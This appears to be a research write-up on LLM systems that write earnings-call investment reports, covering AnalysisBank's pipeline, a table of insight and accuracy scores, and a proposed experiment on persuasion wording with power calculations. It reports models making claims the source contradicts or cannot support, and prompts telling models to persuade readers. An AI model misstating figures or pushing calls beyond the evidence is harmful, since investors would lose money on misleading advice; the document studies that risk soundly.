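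To write a report, the system first extracts important signals from the earnings call and checks them for six common errors. One is labelling an adjusted figure as GAAP, the kind of confusion that made ISSA's account of ABM's results false. The system then finds five relevant patterns, applies each separately and combines the findings.

The composing prompt requires the report to open with the main takeaway, the "dominant bull case" and the key risk, then give a Long, Short or Neutral call for the next day, week and month, each with a reason based on specific data. The model decides these calls as it writes the report, not at an earlier stage, and the prompt doesn't require a conviction percentage. The prompt always requires the bull case but never a full bear case, so even a report with a Short call may open too positively.

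Yang and colleagues tested the system on 132 earnings calls, including the 64 from the contest. A model judge measured the share of claims that offered an insight a careful reading of the source would not give, and the share of figures that were correct.

| Model | Insightful claims, plain prompt | Insightful claims, AnalysisBank | Correct figures, plain prompt | Correct figures, AnalysisBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
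| Qwen3-8B | 6.6% | 18.0% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.7% | 23.8% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.7% | 18.1% | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 16.9% | 99.3% | 98.5% |

Reports became more insightful with all four models, though only slightly with GPT-5.1. They also became a little less accurate. Two human annotators supported the judge's assessment of quality, preferring the AnalysisBank reports to plain-prompt ones in 29 of 30 votes on earnings calls.

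The share of correct figures covers only claims with numbers, so a human annotator also checked a sample of claims with and without numbers, drawn from reports on earnings and on daily market data. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the source contradicted 4.7% of AnalysisBank's claims and 6.6% of those from simpler methods. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 15.3% and 5.5%. The annotator couldn't verify 61% to 69% of the most original claims against the source. A final check that deleted every unsupported claim would therefore remove most of what makes these reports insightful, which is a good reason to label inferences instead.

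After composing a report, AnalysisBank tests whether the text applies each of the five patterns and rewrites the report if one is missing. It doesn't check the finished text against the transcript.

Yang and colleagues also removed the Long, Short and Neutral recommendations before scoring the claims, and they didn't compare the recommendations with share prices or ask readers to make decisions. Their results show that a system can produce detailed analysis without being told to maximise persuasion, but they don't show whether its recommendations are any good.

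### An experiment on the persuasion wording

To isolate the effect of the persuasion wording, researchers could run FinDebate's last three roles twice on the same drafts, once with the instructions to persuade and once without them. The model, evidence, length limit and preservation constraint would stay the same, so both versions of a report would defend the same call at the same conviction level.

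The researchers would use earnings calls held after the model's training data ended and wait a month for the outcomes. They would then select equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, with as many Longs as Shorts in each group. Otherwise, in a rising market, most of the right recommendations could be Longs, and readers who simply like buying shares would appear to recognise good advice.

Each reader would see only one version of a report and wouldn't know the outcome. *ForeSci* (2026), a benchmark for judgements about future AI research, similarly hides outcomes from its three annotators, who rate how convincing each answer is from 1 to 7.

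The experiment would measure three things:

- **Factual errors.** Checkers who don't know which prompt produced a report would compare every claim with the transcript. They would also count omissions from a list of important facts that an analyst had drawn up beforehand.
- **Decisions.** Readers would choose which way they would bet if they had to, then state whether they would actually trade.
- **Probabilities.** Readers would estimate the chance that the call is right, and the researchers would calculate Brier scores.

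#### Right and wrong calls

Suppose the instruction raises the share of readers who follow right calls by R percentage points and the share who follow wrong calls by W. If a fraction q of the calls are right, and readers who don't follow a call bet the other way, then

change in decision accuracy = qR − (1 − q)W.

If R and W are equal, readers get no better or worse at recognising good advice, and the result depends only on whether most of the calls are right. If there are as many right calls as wrong ones, accuracy improves only when R is larger than W.

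This is why the comparison between R and W matters more than the average rise in persuasion. Researchers who know both can work out the effect for a system with any hit rate. For a system that is right 58% of the time, for example, the instruction improves decisions as long as R is more than about 72% of W.

Readers' probability estimates can reveal harm that doesn't show up in their decisions. If their average estimate rises from 60% to 70% for right and wrong calls alike, they may still make the same bets. But if every reader gives the average estimate, the Brier score in the balanced sample worsens from 0.26 to 0.29, and readers who stake more when they feel more confident would risk too much.

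#### How many calls

Suppose about 60% of readers follow a call, and the instruction's true effect varies between calls with a standard deviation of ten points. With m readers for each version of a report, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d between R and W at the usual 5% level requires about

15.7 × (0.48 ÷ m + 0.01) ÷ d²

right calls and the same number of wrong ones, with d as a fraction (0.10 for ten points).

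| Readers per version | Total calls for a 10-point gap | Total calls for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 530 | about 2,140 |
| 10 | about 180 | about 730 |
| 30 | about 80 | about 330 |

With ten readers per version, the 180-call experiment would need about 3,700 readings. At the contest's rate of £8 for 12 reports, that would cost roughly £2,500 before fees and fact-checking.

The gap between right and wrong calls may be smaller than ten points. In *Beyond Turing Test*, the promoter prompt raised the share of changed decisions by about 11 percentage points for buy reports and three for sell reports, with amateurs and professionals combined. The gap could easily be smaller than these effects, so 730 calls is a safer target, at a cost of nearly £10,000.

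Luck in share prices is a more serious problem. Suppose half the calls have strong evidence and are right 60% of the time, while the other half have weak evidence and are right 50% of the time. If the instruction raises the rate at which investors follow strong calls by ten points and weak calls by 20, R is about 14.5 and W about 15.6. The ten-point difference between strong and weak calls shrinks to about one point between R and W, and detecting that would take around 18,000 calls.

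The researchers should therefore also ask several professional analysts, before anyone sees the share prices, whether each transcript supports its call. Comparing well-supported calls with poorly supported ones would remove much of the luck from the results and make an experiment with a few hundred calls worthwhile. The analysts will sometimes disagree or be wrong, so the researchers would still need the share prices to test whether readers' decisions and probabilities were accurate.
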